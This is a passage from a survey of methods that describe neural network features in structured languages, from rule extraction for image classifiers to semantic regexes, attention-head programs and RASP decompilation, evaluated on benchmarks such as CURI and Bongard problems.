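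When Townsend and colleagues extended the chain from the thirteenth convolutional layer back to the eighth, one layer at a time, accuracy fell and the size of the program grew exponentially. Errors in one layer become inputs to the next. If a rule has five conditions, each derived bit is right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, then all five bits are right only 77 percent of the time. The bits also don't record position, while a kernel in the network responds to a particular arrangement of patterns in the layer below. Two patterns side by side give the same bits as the same two patterns in opposite corners, so no rule over those bits can distinguish between the two arrangements.

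Padalkar and colleagues report that NeSyFOLD was more accurate than ERIC on every set of classes they compared, but ERIC's code is proprietary, so they relied on its published figures. The starting networks also differed, because Townsend and colleagues trained VGG16 from scratch for ERIC, while Padalkar and colleagues used a version already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On desert roads, driveways and highways, NeSyFOLD's rules were right 79 percent of the time and ERIC's 75 percent. However, NeSyFOLD's rules were 10 percentage points less accurate than its own network, while ERIC's were 8.6 points less accurate than its network. The difference in size is more convincing, since NeSyFOLD's rules had 60 conditions and ERIC's had 176.

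### M-of-N rules for each layer

A neuron adds up its inputs, so many different combinations of them can activate it, and a rule that requires all its conditions describes this poorly. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) therefore uses Towell and Shavlik's earlier M-of-N rules, which have the form "if 3 of these 4 conditions hold".

They wanted to know how simple a rule for a hidden neuron can be before it becomes inaccurate. The error E(R) of a rule R is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the neuron about whether the neuron is active. To measure complexity, they write the rule out with only "and" and "or" and count the conditions. An M-of-N rule has one clause for every choice of M conditions from N, and each clause has M conditions, so the total is

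    M × (N choose M)

The complexity C(R) is the logarithm of this total, divided by the logarithm of the largest total possible for the neuron's number of inputs. The search looks for the rule with the lowest value of

    L(R) = E(R) + β · C(R)

where β sets the penalty for complexity. Trying every set of inputs would take too long, so the search sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and considers only the strongest one, the strongest two, and so on.

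In one example, a neuron in the first layer of a network for pictures of clothes reads a patch of 25 pixels. As the penalty rose, the best rule went from 5-of-13 to 3-of-4 and then to a single condition. Written out, these have 6,435 conditions, 12 conditions and 1 condition. The 3-of-4 rule made 1.7 times as many errors as the 5-of-13 rule, and the single condition made about five times as many. If the 5-of-13 rule were wrong on 2.5 percent of inputs, the scores would be:

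| Rule | Error | Complexity | L with β = 0 | L with β = 0.1 | L with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 0.025 | 0.49 | **0.025** | 0.074 | 0.51 |
| 3-of-4 | 0.043 | 0.14 | 0.043 | **0.057** | 0.18 |
| 1-of-1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | **0.13** |

The main test used small networks that recognise handwritten digits. To keep errors from building up as they do in ERIC, Odense and d'Avila Garcez let the network compute the inputs to each layer and extracted rules for that layer alone. They still often found no rule for the hidden layers that was both simple and accurate. In the layer just before the output, many inputs had little effect individually but a large one together, so a rule over a few inputs left out too much of that effect. The limited search is probably only part of the explanation, since on small networks a slower method that finds optimal rule lists was about 1 to 3 points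 more accurate at similar complexity.

In the digit network's output layer, by contrast, rules with an average complexity of 0.06 agreed with the units 98.7 percent of the time. But a rule that always answered "inactive" would agree about 90 percent of the time, because each output unit stands for one digit out of ten. For another digit network, whose earlier layers were trained without labels, the output layer had no accurate rules at any complexity.

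Rules that agree with a network on ordinary images can still disagree with it on altered ones. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 images so that the digit network misclassified all of them, and replaced the network's output layer with the most complex rules. The rules classified 376 of the images correctly. Correcting the network's errors may be useful in a classifier, but it means the rules misdescribed the original network on at least those 376 images.

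### Training a vision transformer for extraction

A vision transformer is harder to describe in this way because it has no kernels that each respond to a small area. Information passes between all the patches of the image at every layer, and one extra vector collects a summary for the final classification. Padalkar and Gupta replaced the layer that reads this summary with a new one, the sparse concept layer, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. They trained the model to minimise

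    w₁ · contrastive loss + w₂ · entropy loss + w₃ · sparsity loss

where the three weights w set how much each part matters. The contrastive loss is low when images of the same class produce similar outputs and images of different classes produce dissimilar ones. The entropy loss is low when outputs are close to 0 or 1. An output of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to it, while an output of 0.99 contributes 0.06. The sparsity loss is simply the average output, which keeps most units near 0. On its own it would switch every unit off, but the contrastive loss prevents that, because the classes would then look the same.

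After training, a threshold of 0.5 turns the outputs into bits, and FOLD-SE-M learns the rules as before. Because the outputs are already close to 0 or 1, the threshold discards much less information than it does in NeSyFOLD. Padalkar and Gupta report that the rules have higher average accuracy than a standard vision transformer, whereas NeSyFOLD's rules always reduce accuracy. This suggests that thresholding causes much of the accuracy loss when a network hasn't been trained for it. It doesn't show that rules classify better than a neural layer, because the training also changed the features that the rules use. The rules also describe the new model rather than the standard one.

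### NeuroLogic

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, leave the network unchanged and instead choose units that lose little when reduced to a bit. For each unit and each class, their method tries different thresholds t and computes the purity:

    purity(t) = (share of the class with activation ≥ t)
              + (share of all other inputs with activation < t)

A unit that is active for 90 of 100 sad tweets and inactive for 270 of 300 others has a purity of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. A perfect unit scores 2, and one unrelated to the class scores about 1. For each class, the method keeps the units with the highest purity, each at its best threshold, and treats them as predicates.

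It then records every combination of true and false predicates that occurs among inputs of the class. With three predicates, the combinations might be (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), which gives the rule

    (p1 and p2 and p3) or (p1 and p2 and not p3)

Such a rule covers every training example of the class, but it may also cover examples of other classes, and it includes conditions that don't help tell the classes apart. A decision tree therefore reduces it to the conditions that separate the classes, which here might be "p1 and p2". NeuroLogic can do this at any layer of the network.

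On four small benchmarks, NeuroLogic's rules had a fidelity, or rate of agreement with the network, of between 90 and 93 percent. CGXPLAIN, an earlier method, had higher fidelity on three of them, but NeuroLogic was faster and produced shorter clauses on all four. On a task that separates gamma rays from other particles, for example, NeuroLogic took 17 seconds and had a fidelity of 90.8 percent, with an average clause length of 3.6. CGXPLAIN took 45 seconds and had a fidelity of 91.5 percent, with an average clause length of 11.6. NeuroLogic's highest fidelity was on a weak test, which is to predict which of two types of breast cancer a patient has. Because 91 percent of the patients have the same type, always predicting that type would be about as accurate as the rules.

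Geng and colleagues also applied the method to DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Average purity rose from about 1.1 in the first of its six layers to about 1.8 in the last. With 15 predicates per class from the last layer, the rules classified 80.58 percent of tweets correctly and the network 80.59 percent, so thresholds barely reduced accuracy at this layer. But fidelity could be as low as 61 percent if the rules and the network made their mistakes on different tweets. The rules are also long, with 114 clauses and about 540 conditions across the four classes.

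These conditions still refer to numbered units. To connect them with words, Geng and colleagues masked words in the tweets. If masking a word turned a true clause false, they linked the clause to that word and to its position, such as "at the end" or "after the subject". For sadness, the first two layers depended mostly on common words like "the" and "I", while the last depended on words like "sad", "lost" and "depression". Changing the input and observing the effect gives stronger evidence for a name than measuring overlap with a mask.

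The words capture much less than the units do. When Geng and colleagues used the words to detect sad tweets, the F1 score was 0.499. This was better than the 0.297 from a published dictionary of emotion words, but much lower than one would expect from rules that match the network's accuracy. The comparison with the rules is rough, because the F1 score is for one class and the accuracy is for all four, but it suggests that most of the loss came from translating the units into words rather than from the thresholds or the rule learner.

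## How are features of language models described in a structured language?

NeuroLogic linked a language model's units to single words, but its word list for sad tweets matched those tweets much less well than the units themselves seemed to. A unit may respond to "for" only in computer code, to "the" only between a number and an amount, or to the name of any colour. Describing such patterns requires a language with more structure than a list of words.

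Most of this work describes features rather than neurons, because language models encode each concept in a combination of neurons, as the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) explains. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual training objective for the sparse autoencoders that find these features. For activation vectors x, training minimises the average of

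    ‖x − decode(encode(x))‖² + λ · ‖encode(x)‖₁

The encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, one per feature, and the decoder rebuilds x from that list. The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second term adds up the sizes of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of that push. A feature is active on a token (a word or a piece of one) if its value for that token is above zero.

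The autoencoder numbers its features but doesn't name them. Researchers usually get the names from a second language model, the explainer, which reads passages that activate a feature and writes a sentence about what they share. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) lists some typical labels for features of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One is "technical terms and descriptions related to video compression standards". A reader can't tell from this label whether the word "codec" in a job advertisement would activate the feature.

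### A language for patterns in text

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced the sentence with an expression in a small language. Its name refers to regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. The language has three primitives (symbol, lexeme and field) and four ways to modify or combine them. These examples show what each one matches:

    symbol       [:symbol color:]                             "color"
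    lexeme       [:lexeme color:]                             "color", "colors", "coloring"
    field        [:field color:]                              "red", "blue"
    context      @{:context politics:}([:field color:])       "blue" in "a blue state"
    sequence     [:lexeme color:][:field color:]              "colored yellow"
    alternation  [:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:]                 "and", "or"
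    optional     [:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:] "a red rose", "a daisy"

A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches any grammatical form of a word, and a field matches anything in a category of meaning. The context in the fourth line excludes "blue skies". The question mark in the last line makes the colour optional.

Boggust and colleagues built the language by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages that activate each feature. They added a component when it captured a recurring pattern and kept the language easy to read, and they stopped when the language could describe every feature they examined.

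Any word or phrase can fill the slot in a field or context, so the concept vocabulary is open and the language is less strict than the ones for images. A computer can check a symbol by comparing strings, but no fixed rule determines whether "teal" is a colour or whether a sentence is political, so a person or another language model has to judge. The language also has no "not", so it can't express an exception.

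### Building a description for "p.m."

One feature of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, is active on clock times followed by "p.m.". To describe a feature, the method collects the ten passages that activate it most, each up to 32 tokens long, and marks every token whose activation exceeds 30 percent of the feature's maximum. In an invented passage, "doors open at 7 p.m. on Friday", the activations might be 1 for "at", 8 for "7" and 20 for "p.m.". If 20 is the maximum, the threshold is 6, so the method marks "7 p.m.". Three of the passages might then look like this:

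- doors open at **7 p.m.** on Friday
- arrested shortly after **11:30 p.m.** outside a bar
- snow should end by **4 p.m.** in the valleys

The explainer, GPT-4o-mini, receives these passages with a short definition of the language and four solved examples. Its instructions say to look first for an exact phrase within the marked text. "p.m." is the same in every passage, so it becomes `[:symbol p.m.:]`. The part before it varies, and "7", "11:30" and "4" are not forms of one word, but they are all times, which gives `[:field time:]`. Joining the two in sequence gives

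    [:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]

Next, the explainer checks whether the passages share a topic. If they were all about concerts, it would wrap the expression in a context. Here they are about a concert, an arrest and the weather, so it leaves the expression unchanged. Boggust and colleagues report this expression for the feature.

The explainer receives only passages that activate the feature. "p.m." occurs in all of these passages, but they don't show whether "7 a.m." would also weakly activate the feature. Pix2Code and inductive logic programming use negative examples to settle such questions.

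### Accuracy, length and consistency

Boggust and colleagues tested their method on 100 features per layer from one autoencoder collection for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma-2-2B. They compared it with two standard methods for writing prose descriptions. One gives the explainer five passages with an activation from 0 to 10 beside every token, and the other gives it twenty passages with the most active tokens marked.

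A language model also did the scoring. For clarity, it writes new text to fit the description, and the score is high if this text activates the feature more than random text does. For detection, it judges which passages the description fits, and the score is its accuracy averaged over activating and random passages. Purity is high if the passages it judges to fit are ones that activate the feature. For faithfulness, the researchers strengthen the feature or switch it off, and the evaluator looks for the described pattern in what the model writes next. These are the averages for the smaller Gemma collection:

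| Score | Prose from 5 passages | Prose from 20 passages | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

The conclusion that semantic regexes are as accurate as prose is too strong. The paper tested statistically whether they were less than 5 percent worse, using six scores on each of three collections. They passed in 5 of the 18 comparisons: clarity for all three collections, detection for GPT-2 and one other score for the larger Gemma collection. They beat the five-passage prose on clarity for every collection and on several other scores, but the twenty-passage prose is the stronger competitor.

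Boggust and colleagues note that the models make grammatical errors in a language they have only just been shown. The gap remained when the larger GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o-mini. On a sample of GPT-2 features, the purity of semantic regexes rose from 0.68 to 0.74, while the purity of the twenty-passage prose rose from 0.81 to 0.86. The methods also differ in how many passages the explainer sees and how much of each passage is marked, so the language may not be the only cause of the gap.

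The case for semantic regexes is stronger on length and consistency. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 for the five-passage prose and 139 for the twenty-passage prose. To measure consistency, Boggust and colleagues described the same GPT-2 features five times, each from a different random sample of passages. The semantic regexes were identical 33.6 percent of the time, the five-passage prose 12.2 percent and the twenty-passage prose never. Consistent descriptions make duplicate features easier to find. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma respond to the token "Advertisement". Both received the semantic regex `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, but their prose labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers". Still, two samples produced different semantic regexes about two-thirds of the time, so searching for identical ones would miss many duplicates.

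### Complexity by layer

The descriptions consist of countable components, so Boggust and colleagues could compare whole layers. They described 1,000 features per layer and found that the average number of components rises with depth. In early layers, a single primitive, such as `[:symbol left:]`, describes more of the features. In later layers, lexemes become rarer and fields become more common.

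This fits other evidence that later layers represent more abstract things. But a long expression can also mean that a feature has no single pattern. Boggust and colleagues give `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]` as a simple example of a feature responding to unrelated things. In worse cases, the explainer wrote a long alternation of "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and more, all inside the context "syntax". Counting components gives such a feature a high complexity, although the expression explains almost nothing.

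Expressions can also be too short. `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that is active on names such as "Taylor Swift", but a reader would expect the feature to respond to "guitarist" as well. Boggust and colleagues suggest checking descriptions in a loop to find such errors. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model tests its explanation of a feature on adversarial cases and revises it.

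### Rules from the attention weights

A semantic regex summarises when a feature is active without using the weights that make it active. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived rules from the weights of GPT-2 Small instead. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For the current position t, a head gives every position i up to t a share of its attention:

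    a(t, i) = exp(s(t, i)) / Σ_j exp(s(t, j))

The attention score s(t, i) sums contributions from pairs of features, one active at t (the query) and one at i (the key). The head then sums the values from all positions, weighted by each position's share of attention. A key feature's effect on a given output feature therefore depends on how much attention the key feature attracts from a query and on its value score, which is how much it raises or lowers the output feature.

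A key feature that attracts attention and has a positive value score gives a skip-gram rule, a pattern of two tokens with anything in between. For example, one feature in the first layer follows the rule `[If] … [then]`. It activates at "then" if "If" appeared anywhere earlier.

A key feature that attracts attention but has a negative value score gives an absence rule. For example, one output feature responds to the end of web addresses, with the pattern `[://] … [com]`, unless "twitter" also occurs. In an illustration with invented numbers, exp(s) is 8 for "://" and 2 for all other tokens together, and the value is 1 for "://" and 0 for the others. The output is then 8/10 = 0.8. If "twitter" adds an exp(s) of 10 and has a value of −0.5, the share of attention on "://" falls to 8/20 = 0.4 and the share on "twitter" is 0.5, so the output is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. The word "twitter" lowers the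 output both by taking attention from "://" and by contributing a negative value. This resembles a default rule with an exception, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins".

This kind of competition can also produce counting rules, whose result depends on how often a token occurs. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

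The rules for one output feature come from the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 query features that attend to it most. These 10,000 pairs are ranked either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring how much each pair affects the output on training text. The best pairs, joined by "or", form the description. Around 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe a majority of features well, though features in later layers needed more rules and the rules fitted them less well. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the 100 text prefixes with the strongest activations from 100 with none. It did not include weak activations, which were a problem for the formulas for image neurons.

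Friedman and colleagues report absence rules for over a fourth of features in their abstract and over a third in their introduction. In ordinary text, between 5 and 25 percent of the examples with a skip-gram pattern also contained a distracting token such as "twitter". To check the effect, they added the distracting token to the start of passages, and average activation fell further with each copy. An explainer that reads only strongly activating passages would probably miss such an exception, because those passages don't contain "twitter".

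The rules are easiest to read in the first layer, where the inputs to an attention head correspond to tokens. In later layers, they refer to other features, which need their own descriptions. Friedman and colleagues also assume that a single feature at each position determines attention, although many pairs of features can contribute to one attention score.

### Python programs for attention heads

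*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) describes a whole attention head with a Python program that takes a text and predicts how strongly each token attends to every other token. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote each program from the strongest 2.5 percent of a head's attention weights on simple children's stories, then revised it once using the program's best and worst predictions. The project covered 1,664 heads in four models for about $150.

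The score is a version of intersection over union for numbers. It is the sum of the smaller of the actual and predicted attention weights at each position, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If 0.7 of a token's attention goes to the first token and 0.3 to its neighbour, a program that predicts 1.0 for the first token scores 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. The average score for the best available program was 0.69 in GPT-2, 0.74 in TinyLlama and 0.79 in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

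These averages overstate how well the language model explained individual heads. In TinyLlama, the best program for a head was written for a different head 99.9 percent of the time. The program written for the head itself scored about 0.35 on average, which is 0.39 lower than the best program. Choosing from a library is a legitimate way to find a description, but the language model seldom inferred a head's pattern from that head's data. Many GPT-2 heads also attend mostly to the first token, a pattern that is easy to predict and may have little effect on the model's output.

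Unlike a sentence, a program can replace the thing it describes. Hayes and colleagues replaced the attention weights of heads with weights computed by the programs, starting with the heads that the programs fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent on average. In GPT-2 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama, this did less damage than removing the same heads. In TinyLlama, replacing heads and removing them had indistinguishable effects up to about a quarter of the heads, so those replacements are weak evidence that the programs are right. The programs describe only where a head attends, and the network still computes what information the head passes along.

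### Decompiling a transformer into an algorithm

A rule such as `[If] … [then]` describes what triggers one feature, but not how a network gets from its input to its answer. To explain that, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues translated entire small transformers into RASP programs in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (ICML 2026). *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) describes RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) as a computational model that captures how information can flow in a transformer. In the dialect Huang and colleagues used, `select` and `aggregate` represent attention, `element_wise_op` represents the layers that process each position separately, and `project` turns the result into scores for the next token.

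The method first rewrites the network as an equivalent program. The rewrite is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale activations, can be replaced by linear ones. The program has a separate variable for every path that information can take, so it grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model.

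The second step removes every part that barely affects the output and, where possible, replaces learned matrices with simple operations such as "key equals query". Both models for finding the most frequent character shrank to equivalent three-line programs that count the characters and choose the most common one. Huang and colleagues accept a program if, on at least 90 percent of inputs, its predictions match the network's at every position that matters.

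One of their programs handles brackets nested up to four deep, and at each position it determines which symbols may come next:

    a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
    new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
    logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
    prediction = sigmoid(logits1)

The first line calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers among the tokens so far. Attention produces averages, so the program has no direct count of open brackets. Every string has exactly one start marker, so the program uses the marker's share as its unit. After the marker and "(()", the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. The opening share minus the closing share is 1/4, or one unit, so one bracket is open. The second line allows another opening bracket if this difference is below four units, a closing bracket if it is above zero,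 and the end of the string if it is exactly zero. After the marker and "((((", the shares are 1/5, 4/5 and 0. The difference is four units, so only a closing bracket may follow.

Another program uses two lines to copy a list of distinct numbers. The first line stores, at each position, the number from the previous position. The second finds the position whose stored number equals the current number and outputs the number at that position. For example, if the program is copying 14, 23, 6, 9 and has just written 23, it finds the position of the 6, where 23 is stored, and outputs 6. The same two lines work wherever 23 occurs and however long the list is.

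Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in models that also worked on the longer inputs, so for each task they kept the model that did best on those. At least one model worked on the longer inputs for eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages, and they could decompile models for all eight tasks and nine of the languages. Decompilation always failed for the other three algorithmic tasks and three languages, where no model worked on the longer inputs.

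The link between working on long inputs and being decompilable isn't perfect. Huang and colleagues trained ten copies of a model for each of the eight tasks, using different random starting points. All ten copies for sorting could be decompiled, but only one for counting. On another task, two copies yielded programs although neither worked on long inputs. Correct answers on short inputs don't guarantee a short program either. Of six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on long inputs, three couldn't be decompiled even when only short inputs were considered.

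They haven't applied the method to large language models and doubt that a simple program could describe a whole model, given how varied the training data are. The method might work for parts of a model. Researchers have already found heads in real language models that copy text in the same way as the program above.

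## Which kinds of concepts can these descriptions capture?

Two lines of RASP can describe how a model copies a list because RASP has an operation for looking up the previous position. A Boolean formula over the words in a text has no such operation, so it could only list every possible case. The concepts a description can capture therefore depend on the grammar of its language as well as the vocabulary. They also depend on whether a search finds the right expression among those the grammar allows.

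### What a language needs for each kind of concept

The table orders concepts by what a language must contain to state them. The formulas use notation from several systems, except the last, which is hypothetical.

| Kind of concept | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | there is a dog | `dog(X)` |
| Attribute | there is a red cube | `in(O, X), color(O, red), shape(O, cube)` |
| Boolean combination | a dog or a car, but not both | `(xor (exists_object s dog) (exists_object s car))` |
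| "All" and "some" | every object is a cube | `(forall (λ (u) (eq? (index shape u) cube)) x)` |
| Number | there are three gray objects | `(eq? (count (map (λ (u) (index color u)) x) gray) 3)` |
| Relation | a triangle is close to a circle | `in(O, X), in(P, X), shape(O, triangle), shape(P, circle), closeby(O, P)` |
| Order in time | a door opens | `closed(D, S), open(D, T), before(S, T)` |

All the methods for images can express whether something is present, because this takes only one true-or-false value per image. "A red cube" is harder, because the language must attach both properties to the same object. If NeSyFOLD found one kernel for red things and another for cubes, the condition `red(X), cube(X)`, where X is the image, would also be true of an image with a red sphere and a blue cube. αILP and Pix2Code avoid this by using a variable for the object, and Vision-Language Programs (VLP)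 has a function that checks whether an object of a given type has a given property.

The formulas for single neurons combine concepts pixel by pixel. "Red AND cube" is true at every pixel that is both red and part of a cube, so it can describe a red cube. But AND can't express that an image contains both a dog and a cat, since hardly any pixel shows both.

Most of the languages have "and", "or" and "not", but αILP's clauses and semantic regexes lack "not". Without it, αILP also can't express "all". Its rules require an image to contain certain objects, so adding an object to a positive image can never make the image negative. But adding a sphere to an image that contains only cubes makes "every object is a cube" false, so no set of these rules can express that concept unless someone supplies a predicate for it.

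VLP has no `forall` either, but where counting functions are available, a program can check whether the number of red objects equals the number of all objects. This check is fragile because the prompt for `get_objects` includes an example that leaves out a visible table and cup, neither of which has a property from the list. If the model follows that example, it will omit a plain table from the object list, and the table can't count as an exception to "all objects are red".

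A logic program can express a count such as "at least two dogs" by using two variables and requiring that they refer to different dogs. "Exactly two" also needs "not", to rule out a third dog. NeSyFOLD loses the count when it turns a kernel's response into one bit, unless a kernel happens to respond to groups of a certain size.

To express a relation, a program needs access to at least two objects at once. Pix2Code's object lists contain coordinates, so a program can compare the positions of two boxes. VLP's lists contain no coordinates, and Wüst and colleagues acknowledge that its lack of explicit object representations limits it on spatial relations. Its vocabulary may include a property such as "leftmost", and one of its functions can test whether somebody is holding a surfboard, but its programs cannot express that the cup is to the left of the plate.

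The image languages above have no terms for time, because a single photograph shows only one moment. Order is easier to express in text, as in the rule `[If] … [then]`. Robot planning needs predicates whose truth can change over time, because a planner must predict what each action will make true or false. IVNTR, the system in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025), learns such predicates from demonstrations. It alternates between learning how actions change a predicate and training a network to recognise when the predicate is true, using each step to guide the other.

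### Kandinsky patterns and CURI

A language that can state a concept is of little use if the search never finds the formula, so researchers use collections of visual puzzles to test whether it does. For one such collection, RelKP, Wüst and colleagues made 200 Kandinsky patterns, each with two to six flat shapes. They built the rules from four basic statements: same colour, same shape, same size, and one object is a red triangle. A rule can combine these with "and", "or" and "not" and apply them to all the objects or to separate pairs.

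Rules about pairs are easy to state in English but long when written in logic. A rule about three separate pairs involves six objects, so it needs 15 inequalities to ensure that they are all different, as well as conditions specifying which pairs match in colour or shape.

CURI has 14,929 concepts, illustrated with CLEVR scenes, and eight ways of splitting the concepts into training and test sets. Each split keeps certain combinations out of training. In the intrinsic split, for example, "green" and "metal" never occur together in a training concept. The extrinsic split does the same for properties and positions, such as "red" and location 1. The Boolean split does it for properties and operators, such as "green" and "or", so a score on this split measures how well a system recombines familiar parts as well as whether it can handle "or". The counting split tests 47 new combinations of a property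 and a number. In the complexity split, the training concepts have fewer than ten symbols and the test concepts are longer.

### How well Pix2Code learns each kind

The table shows accuracy on five of the splits. As before, guessing scores 50 percent, and Pix2Code also scores 50 percent on any concept for which it finds no program.

| Split | Neural network, images | Pix2Code, images | Concepts with a program | Neural network, correct object lists | Pix2Code, correct object lists |
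|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 67.9 | 87.4 | 89% | 78.2 | 87.5 |
| Boolean | 67.9 | 78.9 | 71% | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| Extrinsic | 72.6 | 78.3 | 74% | 77.0 | 78.7 |
| Complexity | 65.2 | 72.4 | 82% | 75.1 | 74.2 |
| Counting | 62.2 | 55.5 | 34% | 70.6 | 58.3 |

On images, Pix2Code beats the neural network on every split except counting. Much of this lead comes from its object extractor. With correct object lists, the neural network gains 4 to 10 points and Pix2Code gains less than 3. The lead therefore shrinks to 9 points on intrinsic properties and disappears on complexity.

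Counting is the clearest example of a concept that the language can express but the search often fails to find. Pix2Code found programs for only 16 of the 47 counting concepts on average, and those programs were right about 66 percent of the time. Perception errors explain little of this, since giving the system correct object lists raised the overall score by less than 3 points. Counting is difficult partly because `count` compares whole elements of a list. To count gray objects, the search must discover that it first needs to use `map` to replace each object with its colour. When Wüst and colleagues added ready-made functions for counting attributes, accuracy rose to nearly 90 percent, so the search was probably the main obstacle.

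Pix2Code does much better when the number of objects changes but the concept doesn't mention a number. In the test with "all objects are cubes", it stayed at 100 percent, while the neural network's score fell from 77 percent on the original scenes to 70 with five objects, 58 with eight and 56 with ten. The negative images contained a single sphere or cylinder among the cubes, which a network may overlook more easily as the scene fills up. Both systems trained on correct object lists, so this test provides little evidence about perception in crowded scenes.

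The second concept in that test, "all objects are metal and one is gray", is weaker evidence. The neural network scored only 60 percent on the original scenes, so it had barely learned the concept, and we can learn little about the effect of adding objects from its low score with ten.

On photographs, Pix2Code's failures may come from the same weakness in counting or from errors by the object extractor, and seven concepts are too few to separate the two causes. Pix2Code scored only 68 percent on "three persons" and found no program for "two dogs", and both concepts require counting. It also found no program for "there exists a book or a teddy bear", which requires only presence and an "or", so extractor errors can prevent it from learning even a simple concept.

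### Bongard problems

The Bongard problems, a set of visual puzzles from 1970, are harder because they have no fixed list of attributes. The solver sees two groups of drawings and must find the rule that separates them. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) describes how Bongard-LOGO adapted the format for deep learning and how later collections replaced the drawings with real-world images.

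Wüst and colleagues tested VLP on three of these later collections, whose tasks each have six positive and six negative examples. Bongard-HOI is about how people interact with objects. In one task, positive images show people carrying surfboards, and negative images show people surfing or standing near a board. Bongard-OpenWorld uses freer concepts. Bongard-RWR translates the abstract rules of the original puzzles into photographs. For each method, the table gives the highest average score among the five vision-language models.

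| Test set | Example of a rule | Tasks | Direct prompting | VLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard-HOI | carry surfboard | 166 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | lighthouse by sea | 200 | 68.5 | 67.5 |
| Bongard-RWR | triangular objects | 60 | 55.8 | 58.3 |

Guessing would again score 50 percent, and Bongard-RWR has only 120 test images, two per task, so 58.3 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. VLP seems to help when the concept is an action with an object, but there is little sign that it can find abstract visual rules. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

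A low score on a Bongard problem could mean that a model can't find the rule or that it can't see whether an image follows it. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) tests these separately. In one task, a vision-language model receives the correct rule and only has to classify the images. In the other, it has to find the rule. The paper argues that many of the puzzles need both the broad knowledge of a vision-language model and the geometric precision of a program, so its system writes programs with adjustable parameters to help choose the right English rule.

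### When the vocabulary lacks a word

A language can only approximate a concept that its vocabulary has no word for, even if its grammar is right. For example, the neuron formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" approximated the concept of vertical rails. Such a list can fit the images used in the search and still fail on other objects with vertical rails, such as a fence.

VLP produced a similar approximation for "carry surfboard". With one of the models, the program learned from 100 examples accepts an image if someone in it is walking with a surfboard or holding one. Holding a board is enough, so the program would also accept a person who sits on the beach and holds one upright.

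VLP gets its vocabulary from a model that has seen the task's images, so nobody has to predict which words will be useful. To check how often this vocabulary lacks a needed word, Wüst and colleagues gave GPT-4o the words from each task's correct rule and asked whether the vocabulary contained them or close equivalents. Words were missing most often on Bongard-RWR, for objects, properties and actions alike. This fits the low scores there, although some of the needed words came from GPT-4o's interpretation of vague rules. Models may also fail to use a word that is in the vocabulary. On CLEVR-Hans3, for example, they proposed "small" and "large" as properties but often left them out when listing the objects in an image.

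### Adding a word from a few examples

People can also extend a vocabulary by teaching the system a new word. *FALCON* (Mei, Mao and colleagues, 2022) learns a new concept from one or a few images, each paired with a sentence. Given "the object left of the yellow cube is red", it uses the words already in its vocabulary to find the object, then treats that object as an example of "red". Further sentences, such as "red is a kind of color", can relate the new word to known ones.

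FALCON represents each concept as a box in a space with many dimensions and each object as a tiny box, almost a point. The probability that something in box b also belongs to concept a is the share of b that lies inside a:

    Pr(a | b) = volume(a ∩ b) / volume(b)

In two dimensions, a box's volume is its area. Suppose the box for "vireo", a kind of bird, has an area of 0.16 and entirely contains the box for "white-eyed vireo", which has an area of 0.02. The probability that a white-eyed vireo is a vireo is then 0.02/0.02 = 1, and the probability that a vireo is a white-eyed vireo is 0.02/0.16 = 0.125. Boxes can therefore represent one concept as a special case of another.

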